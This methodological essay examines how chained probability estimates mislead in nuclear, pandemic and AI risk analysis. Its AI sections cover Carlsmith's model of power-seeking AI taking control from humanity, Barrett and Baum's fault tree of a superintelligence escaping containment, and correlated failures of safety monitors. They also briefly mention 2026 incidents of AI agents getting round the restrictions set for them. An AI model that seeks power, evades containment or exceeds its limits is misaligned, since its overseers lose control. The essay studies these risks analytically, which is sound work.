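In the false-alarm model, correlation between the launch probabilities in calm and crisis widens the range without changing the mean, because the model adds the two branches. But within the calm branch, the model multiplies the chance that officers promote an alarm by the chance that leaders then launch. If both officers and leaders trust their instruments too much, the model's estimates of both probabilities are too low. If the two uncertainties moved together completely, the mean for the calm branch would rise from about 0.9% to about 1.5% a year.

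In the panels, each forecaster's view of whether leaders can stop a nuclear war once it has begun probably affects their answers at several stages. If Samotsvety trimmed its answers separately at each stage, the ends of its range may not match any one forecaster's chain of estimates.

The bird flu estimate is the hardest to correct for dependence, because spread and deadliness may fall together in a weakened virus, or one may rise as the other falls. The table shows Lipsitch and Inglesby's expected deaths per laboratory-year, recalculated with each uncertain input distributed evenly between its limits on a logarithmic scale.

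| Spread and deadliness | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 140,000 | 6,000 to 560,000 |
| Fully correlated | 230,000 | 3,000 to 1.1 million |
| Exactly opposed | 64,000 | 26,000 to 120,000 |

The top of the range is about 370 times the bottom if the two traits rise and fall together, and less than five times the bottom if they trade off exactly. The mean changes much less between the two cases, by a factor of less than four. A government can therefore estimate the expected number of deaths without knowing the trade-off precisely, but it needs to know the trade-off to judge how bad the true figure could be.

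The extinction estimate gives no range for its last stage, and this omission affects the result more than dependence does. Suppose that the last stage's probability, 1 in 10,000, could be up to a hundred times higher or lower, again evenly on a logarithmic scale. If its error is independent of the error in the accident rate, the 90% range is about 0.1 to 1,200 in a million per century. If weak government makes both accidents and a failed response more likely, and the errors are fully correlated, the range is about 0.03 to 4,200. The published range is 1.6 to 80, so adding uncertainty to the last stage widens it far more than correlating the errors does.

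## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI catastrophe and its range

Analysts have also multiplied stage probabilities to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, though they have even less of a record to work from. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six probabilities to estimate a roughly 5% chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with disastrous results for humanity's future. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and called the estimate subjective and highly unstable. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

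### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what having power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. He worries that some will seek power in ways nobody intended, because of a problem with their objectives.

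| Premise | Assumes | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | Nothing | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 1–3 | 65% | 14% |
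| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible future | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

Each value is conditional on all the earlier premises, so multiplying the values gives the probability that all six premises are true. The conditions matter most for premise 4. If premises 2 and 3 are true, companies are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. Without any conditions, 65% would be a startling probability for a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

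Carlsmith set all six values by judgment rather than from a count of past cases. The 65% for premise 1 is his forecast, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. For premise 3, he considered how hard it is to control a system's objectives when developers select systems by their measured behaviour, but he also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems. He admits he hadn't thought much about premise 6.

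Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. As with Hellman's estimate for Cuba, the product is a lower bound only for someone who thinks none of the values is too high.

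### How far the product moves

In a footnote, Carlsmith reports that the product varied from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises. He does not list those probabilities. A product of 1% requires the six to have a geometric mean of about 46%, and a product of 40% requires one of about 86%. The geometric mean in his main estimate is 61%.

This is endpoint multiplication. When Carlsmith drew the premises from distributions instead, the range became somewhat narrower, but he cautioned that sampling misses some correlations. He also found that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Alex Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, which takes the use of distributions further, reports a headline risk of 1.6%.

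Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the product. Lowering every value by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising every value by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, almost eight times as much. Premises 3 and 5 contribute most to the difference because they have the lowest values, 40% each, so a ten-point change is proportionally largest for them.

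If each premise's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between those limits, and the errors are independent, the 90% range is about 3% to 7%. If a single misjudgement shifts all six probabilities together, the range is 1.8% to 11.6%. Both ranges depend on the ten-point margin, which is arbitrary and small compared with how much people disagree about the premises.

Carlsmith's note about his revised estimate gives no new values for the premises. Setting the first two to 100% would raise the product only to 9.9%. To get clearly above 10%, he must have become more worried about at least one later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

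### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to assess the report and give their own probabilities. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it said it preferred even rough numbers to words such as "plausible". Carlsmith published the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and later added forecasts from 21 superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment. The second column of numbers below covers the nine reviewers who gave a value for every premise.

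| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest and highest reviewer | Median superforecaster, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 25%, 90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20%, 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 0.1%, 80% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10%, 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 0.5%, 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50%, 98% | 40% |

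Twelve reviewers gave overall probabilities, which range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of about four million. This range reflects differences of opinion, like the range of answers to Senator Lugar's survey. The middle six estimates run from 0.5% to 12%. Seven of the twelve fall outside the 1.6% to 12.7% range produced by raising or lowering all of Carlsmith's premise probabilities by ten percentage points.

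Thorstad, the critic of high estimates for pandemics, gave the lowest total, about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Two premises account for a factor of 32,000. He gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% because he saw too little argument that AI systems would seek power, and premise 5 a probability of 0.5% because he doubted that humanity could lose power permanently. His values for premises 1 and 6 are higher than Carlsmith's.

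Reviewers who gave a high value to one premise tended to give high values to others. Averaging the nine complete sets of estimates premise by premise and then multiplying gives 5.6%, while multiplying each person's values first and then averaging gives 11%. Similarly, the superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%.

### Causes that the premises share

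Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest total, published his objections together with Carlsmith's answers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Much of the exchange is about what might make several premises true at once.

One candidate is the difficulty of alignment, which means giving AI systems the objectives their designers intend. The conditional wording partly accounts for this, because premise 3 is about difficulty and the later premises assume it. But premise 3 doesn't distinguish between a hard problem and a nearly impossible one. If systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, it would be more likely that alignment is nearly impossible, and an analyst has to remember this when choosing a value for premise 5.

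The speed of progress is easier to overlook because none of the premises mentions it. If AI capabilities grow very fast, developers have little time to learn from small failures, so both heavy damage and a complete loss of control become more likely. Suppose fast and slow growth are equally likely, and premises 4 and 5 have probabilities of 50% and 20% with slow growth and 80% and 60% with fast growth. The averages are Carlsmith's 65% and 40%, which multiply to 26%, but the probability that both premises hold is 29%.

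That correction raises his total only from 5.1% to 5.7%. Even the strongest possible link between premises 4 and 5 could not raise it above 7.9%. Dependence between two stages mattered far more in Fouchier's estimate, which multiplied two factors of one in a hundred.

Soares thinks the link is strong. He expects few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so he doubts the world would get a warning on that scale. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and said he was considering a higher value for premise 5.

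Carlsmith's candidates for common causes included very fast progress and the general incompetence of governments and companies. Another was the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent researcher who expects advanced AI to end in disaster, is right about most things. His being right wouldn't cause any of the events, but anyone who became convinced of it would assign a higher probability to nearly every premise. The uncertainties about the premises therefore depend on each other, and careful conditional wording can't remove that dependence.

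### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky also coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the suspected tendency of long chains to make events look too unlikely. In his account, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), people may multiply unconditional probabilities, or try to condition each stage on the earlier ones but adjust too little, because imagining a surprise has less effect than seeing it happen. They may forget that an event can come about by other routes. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 presidential nomination might fail.

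Soares applied this to Carlsmith's report. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain gives each stage about 50%, so n stages multiply to about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares also tested his own estimates, and got a 77% chance of catastrophe from three broad premises and 69% from six narrower ones. He took the difference as a sign that he had not conditioned each premise strongly enough on the earlier ones, although a longer chain may also give a lower figure because it excludes some routes to catastrophe.

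Two other reviewers also got lower figures by multiplying than by estimating directly. Ben Garfinkel's probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, and he wrote that he would have expected closer to a couple of per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo's multiplied to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he distrusted the multiplication. These comparisons, which the Carnegie workshops lacked, show that multiplying can lower a person's estimate, but not that the higher, direct estimate is more accurate.

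Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem with a shorter version of the argument, whose three premises have values of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If the result depended mainly on the number of stages, the shorter chain should have given a clearly higher figure. But this is a weak test, because he chose the values to be consistent with the longer version and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The shorter version should not give a lower figure than the longer one, since it covers every case that the longer one does, but the difference is within his rounding.

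He also restated the argument as an estimate of the chance of survival, which comes to about 95%. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had objected that 95% seemed "an awful lot of confidence" that no such disaster would happen. Soares argued that the restatement changes nothing, because humanity still survives if any one of the six premises fails. He proposed a chain in which survival requires all of the following: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

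In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland made the related complaint that asking how to avoid catastrophe, instead of how to reach a state where it is very unlikely, might bias everyone towards low estimates.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. If it had an even chance of surviving whenever at least one was missing, its total chance would be 61% instead of 22.5%. Multiplying probabilities can therefore make either survival or catastrophe look unlikely, depending on which one an analyst describes as requiring several conditions.

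His more general defence is that some claims require many things to be true. He gives the example of predicting that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Stating this as a single event would hide how unlikely it is. He thinks an analyst should split an argument at its natural divisions and make any common cause a separate premise. Kaufman defends the method on practical grounds. Businesses often estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, which he says works much better than guessing the overall rate.

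### How both objections fare with the earlier estimates

Hellman added a stage for escalation, which may have made his result two to ten times too low. In Barrett and colleagues' terrorist route, adding a stage with a range from 0 to 100% would have halved the average risk. Fouchier's long list of safety measures is an even clearer case of extra stages lowering an estimate, because he treated the measures as nearly independent.

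But extra stages don't always lower an estimate. Splitting Hellman's crisis rate into two factors didn't change the product, because both numbers came from the same record. The same applies when a businessman multiplies measured rates for each step. Extra stages can make an estimate too low when their probabilities have no evidence behind them, because a cautious analyst tends to give each a moderate value.

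An estimate with too few stages can hide just as much. Dividing Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 10,000 into separate stages would have made the missing evidence obvious, though it would not have produced better data. In the dispute over London, separate stages allowed Scoblic and Samotsvety to trace most of their disagreement to one belief about escalation. Carlsmith's premises likewise let readers see where Thorstad disagrees with him in his review, which they could not have learned from the total alone.

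Both objections are therefore correct about some chains. The objection that there are too many stages is only moderately strong against Carlsmith's chain. At least three stages seem necessary, because timelines, the difficulty of alignment and society's failure to respond are separate questions on which a person can hold different views. The case for six is weaker, particularly for separating premises 4 and 5, which Soares regards as nearly the same event.

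### The premises in 2026

Carlsmith estimated these probabilities in 2021, and the first two premises have since become much more likely. Companies now compete to build and sell more capable AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. It is debatable whether any current agent fully meets the definition of an APS system, but the premises allow until 2070. Raising both probabilities to 95% and leaving the others unchanged gives an overall probability of 8.9%.

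Evidence about the later premises is much thinner. In *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence for assessing catastrophic AI risk. He compares the problem to predicting the roll of a die when only three of its sides are known, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Reporting only the middle of that range hides the fact that half the die is unknown, much as reporting only Carlsmith's 5% hides the uncertainty in his estimate.

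Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 bear on premises 3 and 4. They show that developers can release or test a system without being able to keep it within the limits they set, which makes it more plausible that unsafe systems will look attractive enough to deploy. However, an agent may get round a restriction simply to finish its task rather than to gain power, so investigators would need to find out why it did so.

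The incidents are also weak evidence of whether the damage will reach the threshold in premise 4. Carlsmith set it at $1 trillion for all failures combined, more than his figure of $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster. If an average incident cost $10 million, reaching the threshold would take 100,000 of them. Many small incidents could add up by 2070, but a few cases in one year do not establish a trend in cost.

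Carlsmith already expected a good number of smaller failures before any very large one, so such incidents should change his estimate less than that of someone who had thought them unlikely. How people respond to the incidents matters more. Much of the 35% chance he gave to premise 4 being false rested on people heeding such warnings, so effective new safeguards would lower his probability for premise 4, and a weak response would raise it. Soares predicted that society would squander its warnings, as he thought it had after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith pointed out that much smaller nuclear accidents had held back nuclear power for decades.

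Evidence about an early premise can also change the probability of a later one. When Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of 40%, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive much sooner, that reason for optimism largely disappears. Suppose the 40% was a weighted average of 60% if the systems arrive early and 30% if they arrive late, with a one-in-three chance of early arrival. Learning that they will arrive early then raises premise 3 to 60%. With the first two premises at 95%, the total becomes 13.4% instead of 8.9%.

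The change can be in the opposite direction if the same news includes evidence that ordinary training makes capable systems safe. It also depends on how an analyst judges the remaining premises. In 2023, the superforecasters' values for the first three premises multiplied to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their values for the last three multiplied to 0.5%, compared with his 25%.

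## AI risk models that use distributions and links between stages

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree to describe many paths by which an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, could seize control from humanity. It gives no numbers, unlike Carlsmith's chain, which has a single path and one number for each premise. Barrett and Baum had helped write the false-alarm model of nuclear war three years earlier. A journal published the final version of their AI paper in 2017.

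### A fault tree without probabilities

In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself, or designs better successors, until the result is superintelligent. The superintelligent AI then gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen.

| Condition | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | It may be physically impossible or beyond human ability |
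| Someone builds a seed AI | Review boards stop risky projects |
| Containment fails | Limits on self-improvement, built-in restrictions, or other AI systems hold it back |
| Human attempts to give it safe goals fail | Designers or trainers succeed |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Very intelligent minds may turn out to be cooperative |
| Nothing deters it | Humans convince it that a catastrophe is against its interests |

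The tree branches below these conditions. A seed AI could have a new design or copy a whole human brain, so an OR joins the two routes. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model, so an AND joins those steps. Barrett and Baum also drew arrows from possible interventions, such as safety research, to the events they might influence.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities in their fault tree because many of the values were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They were also unsure of the logic in one part of the tree. Developers might build four kinds of safety measure into a seed AI before it starts improving itself, and might take other measures while it does so. Any one measure might be enough, or all of them might be necessary. Barrett and Baum marked these junctions "AND/OR?" and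 suggested giving each possibility a probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that five measures are meant to make an AI's goals safe, and each has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough, the goals are unsafe only if all five fail, which has a probability of 3%. If all five are necessary, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, and the probability is 97%. But if the measures always succeed or fail together, the probability is 50% in both cases. An analyst therefore has to consider together how many measures are needed and how strongly their failures are linked.

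Barrett and Baum's description of containment has a similar problem, probably by accident. They write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if restrictions on the finished superintelligence fail, but in the next sentence they require both to fail. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% under the first reading and 25% under the second. The second fits their definition of containment better, since either barrier alone would stop the AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

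They also identify a cause that could push two of the six conditions in opposite directions. A seed AI built early might improve slowly, which would make it easier to contain, but there would be less time to work out safe goals. Suppose containment has a 40% chance of failing and goal safety an 80% chance if the AI comes early, with the two figures swapped if it comes late. If early and late are equally likely, multiplying the average chances of failure (60% each) gives 36%, while the correct probability that both fail is 32%.

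More often, the links between safeguards raise the risk. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises "linear" models of AI existential risk for this reason. He argues that because layers of protection are related, even someone with no reason to favour success or failure at any layer should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears. For example, four independent layers that each fail half the time all fail about 6% of the time, but this can rise to 50% if they share a weakness.

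In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) later put some numbers into the model and used it to represent a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two prominent writers on superintelligence. Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed, among other things, about whether an AI might develop values that humans would find desirable without anyone giving it those values. In an initial analysis, Baum and his colleagues found that variation in expert judgement could have a large effect on the estimated risk.

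### How one survey gave both 1.6% and 17%

Bates's headline risk of 1.6% came from a survey of 42 readers of three online forums, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but dropped the 2070 deadline and covered only AI that escapes human control. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasters, giving each one a randomly chosen respondent's answer for each premise. A simulated forecaster might therefore combine the most worried respondent's answer on one premise with the least worried respondent's answer on the next. Bates took this method from a study of why humans have found no alien civilisations.

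About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of their odds, which Samotsvety also used. Their ordinary mean was about 9.6%. In the discussion, a reader suggested keeping each respondent's answers together, and Bates reported the results.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Premises drawn from different people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
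| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The highest figure is eleven times the lowest, although all four come from the same survey. (Some respondents skipped questions, which accounts for a little of the difference between the rows.)

An example with two forecasters shows why mixing people's answers matters. One gives each of six premises a probability of 90%, and the other gives each 30%, so their products are 53% and 0.07%. The next table shows the results when a program picks one of the two forecasters' probabilities at random for each premise.

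| Premises with the 90% answer | Product | Share of results if mixed | Share if kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 5 | 18% | 9.4% | 0 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 23.4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 31.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 23.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9.4% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.07% | 1.6% | 50% |

Only one mixed result in 32 matches either forecaster's overall estimate. Nearly four fifths lie between 0.7% and 5.9%, and neither forecaster's estimate is in that range. Mixing lowers the mean from 27% to 4.7%. It would be reasonable if the forecasters' errors were unrelated, but the same forecaster gives the higher answer all six times. A reader made the same objection to Bates, adding that if a forecaster proves wrong about the first premise, people should trust that forecaster's other five answers less.

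Bates accepted that this was the strongest objection, but replied that the correlations in the survey were modest and mostly between questions about the difficulty of alignment. They still nearly doubled the mean. Keeping each of Carlsmith's reviewers' answers together had almost the same effect, raising the average from 5.6% to 11%.

The choice between the two averages matters even more. The 1.6% is low mainly because the geometric mean gives very small values so much influence. Bates argued that AI researchers overestimate the risk because they ignore how uncertain each premise is, and one low value is enough to make the whole product small. Most of the products are small, but when the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so uncertainty alone can't lower the mean.

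For example, suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%, and the ordinary mean gives 10%. If humanity faced many such situations, about one in ten would end in catastrophe, so 10% is the right figure for a bet or an insurance premium. Defenders of the geometric mean pointed out that it has done well in tests of methods for combining forecasts. But one of its advocates recommends the ordinary mean for models whose assumptions exclude each other, which is closer to the situation here.

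Bates also merged some of the six premises to leave four. Very low results became less common, but the headline figure hardly changed. A critic expected that allowing for other model structures would raise the estimated risk substantially. In a follow-up essay, Bates let alignment be solved either before or after AI became capable of causing a catastrophe, and the estimated risk fell by about a third. These two results don't show how other structures would change the estimate.

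### Distributions for each step of a cyberattack

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes analyses of catastrophic AI risk as hard to use for setting risk thresholds or choosing between safeguards. A group led by the organisation SaferAI started with a less extreme danger, criminals and governments using AI in cyberattacks. Lohn notes that such attacks are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them.

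Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they calculated:

expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The models split an attack's probability of success into probabilities for each step, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. The attack succeeds only if every step does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, sets out the general approach and thanks Seth Baum among its advisers and reviewers.

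For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Tasks from two tests of hacking skill defined the levels, so an expert might estimate how likely a step was to succeed if the attackers' AI could solve a particular task. For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five different experts, and one human checked its answers.

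The model handles dependence better than most earlier chains. The AI's test score affects many of the inputs, so a more capable system can raise several together. The simulation also takes all its inputs from one expert before moving to another, which avoids the mixing in Bates's survey. But once it has chosen an expert and a test score, the model as described does not link that expert's errors across steps. An expert who underestimates how careless companies are will probably give estimates that are too low for several steps, and drawing separately from that expert's ranges will make the result look too certain.

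The conditioning may also be incomplete. Murray and colleagues asked for the probability of each step given that the previous step had succeeded, and treated this as equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps. The two are equivalent if an attacker can reach a step only by passing all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues allow the steps to be in a different order from the real attack. Suppose half of all companies are badly defended and each of five steps succeeds against them 90% of the time, while the other half are well defended and each step succeeds 30% of the time.

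| Each step conditioned on | Probability that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% |
| The previous step only | 19% |
| All earlier steps | 30% |

After four successes, the target is almost certainly a badly defended company. An expert who considers only the last success will miss most of the evidence for this. Experts who imagined an attack still under way would probably have avoided the error without being told to.

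Based on the models, the AI systems of October 2025 appear to have raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The published ranges cover only the middle half of the simulated results. For ransomware, a few very high values pull the mean of the human experts' results above the range, so a company that planned for the top of the range would be planning for less than the average loss.

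The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the language model's figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplication compounds such errors. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is about 1/37 of the correct value.

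In two scenarios, including state espionage, access to AI seemed to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's assessment that current AI tools would hinder the attackers. The other reason is that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for attacks without AI. For example, a lognormal quantity with a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.1 to 10 has a mean of 2.7. Narrowing the range to between 0.5 and 2 lowers the mean to 1.1 without changing the median. A modeller could mistake the lower mean for evidence that AI makes attacks less harmful.

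Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out how defenders might respond, treated each step as a complete success or failure, and did not model rare, extremely costly attacks separately. Adding the nine scenarios together would not give the total risk from cyberattacks, because many kinds of attack are missing. Several of these gaps would matter even more in a model of an AI catastrophe, because that model would be estimating the risk of a rare, extreme outcome.

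### Questions that resolve by 2030

Forecasters can also work backwards from the overall probability of the catastrophe. They choose an earlier event and estimate how likely the catastrophe would be if the event happened and if it did not. Repeating this on each branch produces a conditional question tree. Unlike a chain, the tree keeps the branches where an event does not happen, so it includes catastrophes that occur without that event.

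The answers have to satisfy a simple rule, where C is the catastrophe and E the earlier event:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their beliefs the most.

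The question that could move a forecast furthest isn't always the most useful. Suppose a forecaster who starts at 20% would move to 40% if an event with a 10% probability happened. Her current forecast must equal the probability-weighted average of her possible later forecasts, so she must move to 17.8% if the event doesn't happen. The expected size of her change is therefore 4 percentage points. For an event with even odds that would move her only to 25% or 15%, it is 5 points.

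The rule also limits how quickly the two groups could come to agree. The probability of a catastrophe given an event can't exceed the overall probability of a catastrophe divided by the probability of the event. If a sceptic puts the overall risk at 0.12%, an event with a 10% probability can raise that estimate to 1.2% at most. Only an event the sceptic gives a probability of 0.6% or less could raise it to 20%. If the worried group thinks the same event is quite likely, they should lower their estimate if it doesn't happen. Such a question is valuable because the two groups disagree about it now and can check the answer within a few years.

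### Reporting an estimate so that others can check it

The nuclear and pandemic estimates suggest that analysts should explain how they made each range when they report AI risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's survey range for engineered pandemics, 0.05% to 2% a century, combines an answer about natural pandemics with one about engineered ones. Analysts should state whether an AI risk range contains every value they consider possible, 90% of a simulation's results, the middle half, or the answers of different people.

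Even a correctly labelled range may not show how little evidence there is. Lohn suggests reporting the certainty the evidence gives for a catastrophe, the certainty it gives against one, and the remaining ignorance. A probability of 25% could come from 25% certainty of catastrophe and 75% certainty of safety. It could also come from 0.1% certainty of catastrophe and 0.3% certainty of safety, with 99.6% ignorance. A policymaker might want immediate safeguards in the first case and more research in the second.

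Analysts should also state what each stage's probability is conditional on, especially when several safeguards are meant to stop the same failure. Fouchier credits quarantine with a hundredfold reduction. But if a tenth of exposures go unnoticed and drugs prevent four fifths of the infections from the rest, over a third of infected workers never enter quarantine, and the reduction is less than threefold. An AI developer could make the same mistake by multiplying the failure rate of a monitoring system by that of a human reviewer who looks only at what the system flags.

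When several experts contribute, publishing each person's full set of answers takes very little effort. Carlsmith's reviewers did this, so anyone can either average their answers at each stage and then multiply, or multiply each reviewer's answers and then average the results. Samotsvety did not publish which answers came from the same forecaster across the stages of a nuclear strike on London, so nobody can check how trimming the extreme answers affected its result.

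A simulation is worth running at least twice, once with independent errors and once with errors that rise and fall together. In the false-alarm model, linking the errors this way would raise the average calm-period risk from about 0.9% to 1.5% a year. The width of the uncertainty range can change far more, especially in a chain with many steps.

When a model could have more than one structure, the results for each need to be reported separately. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler published one range for launches at any time and another for launches only in a crisis, so readers can see that the lower end of the first depends on leaders being willing to launch in peacetime. In the example with five AI safety measures, giving equal weight to all four combinations of the two uncertain gates produces an average of 50%, which hides the fact that the measures almost always work under one structure and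 almost always fail under another.
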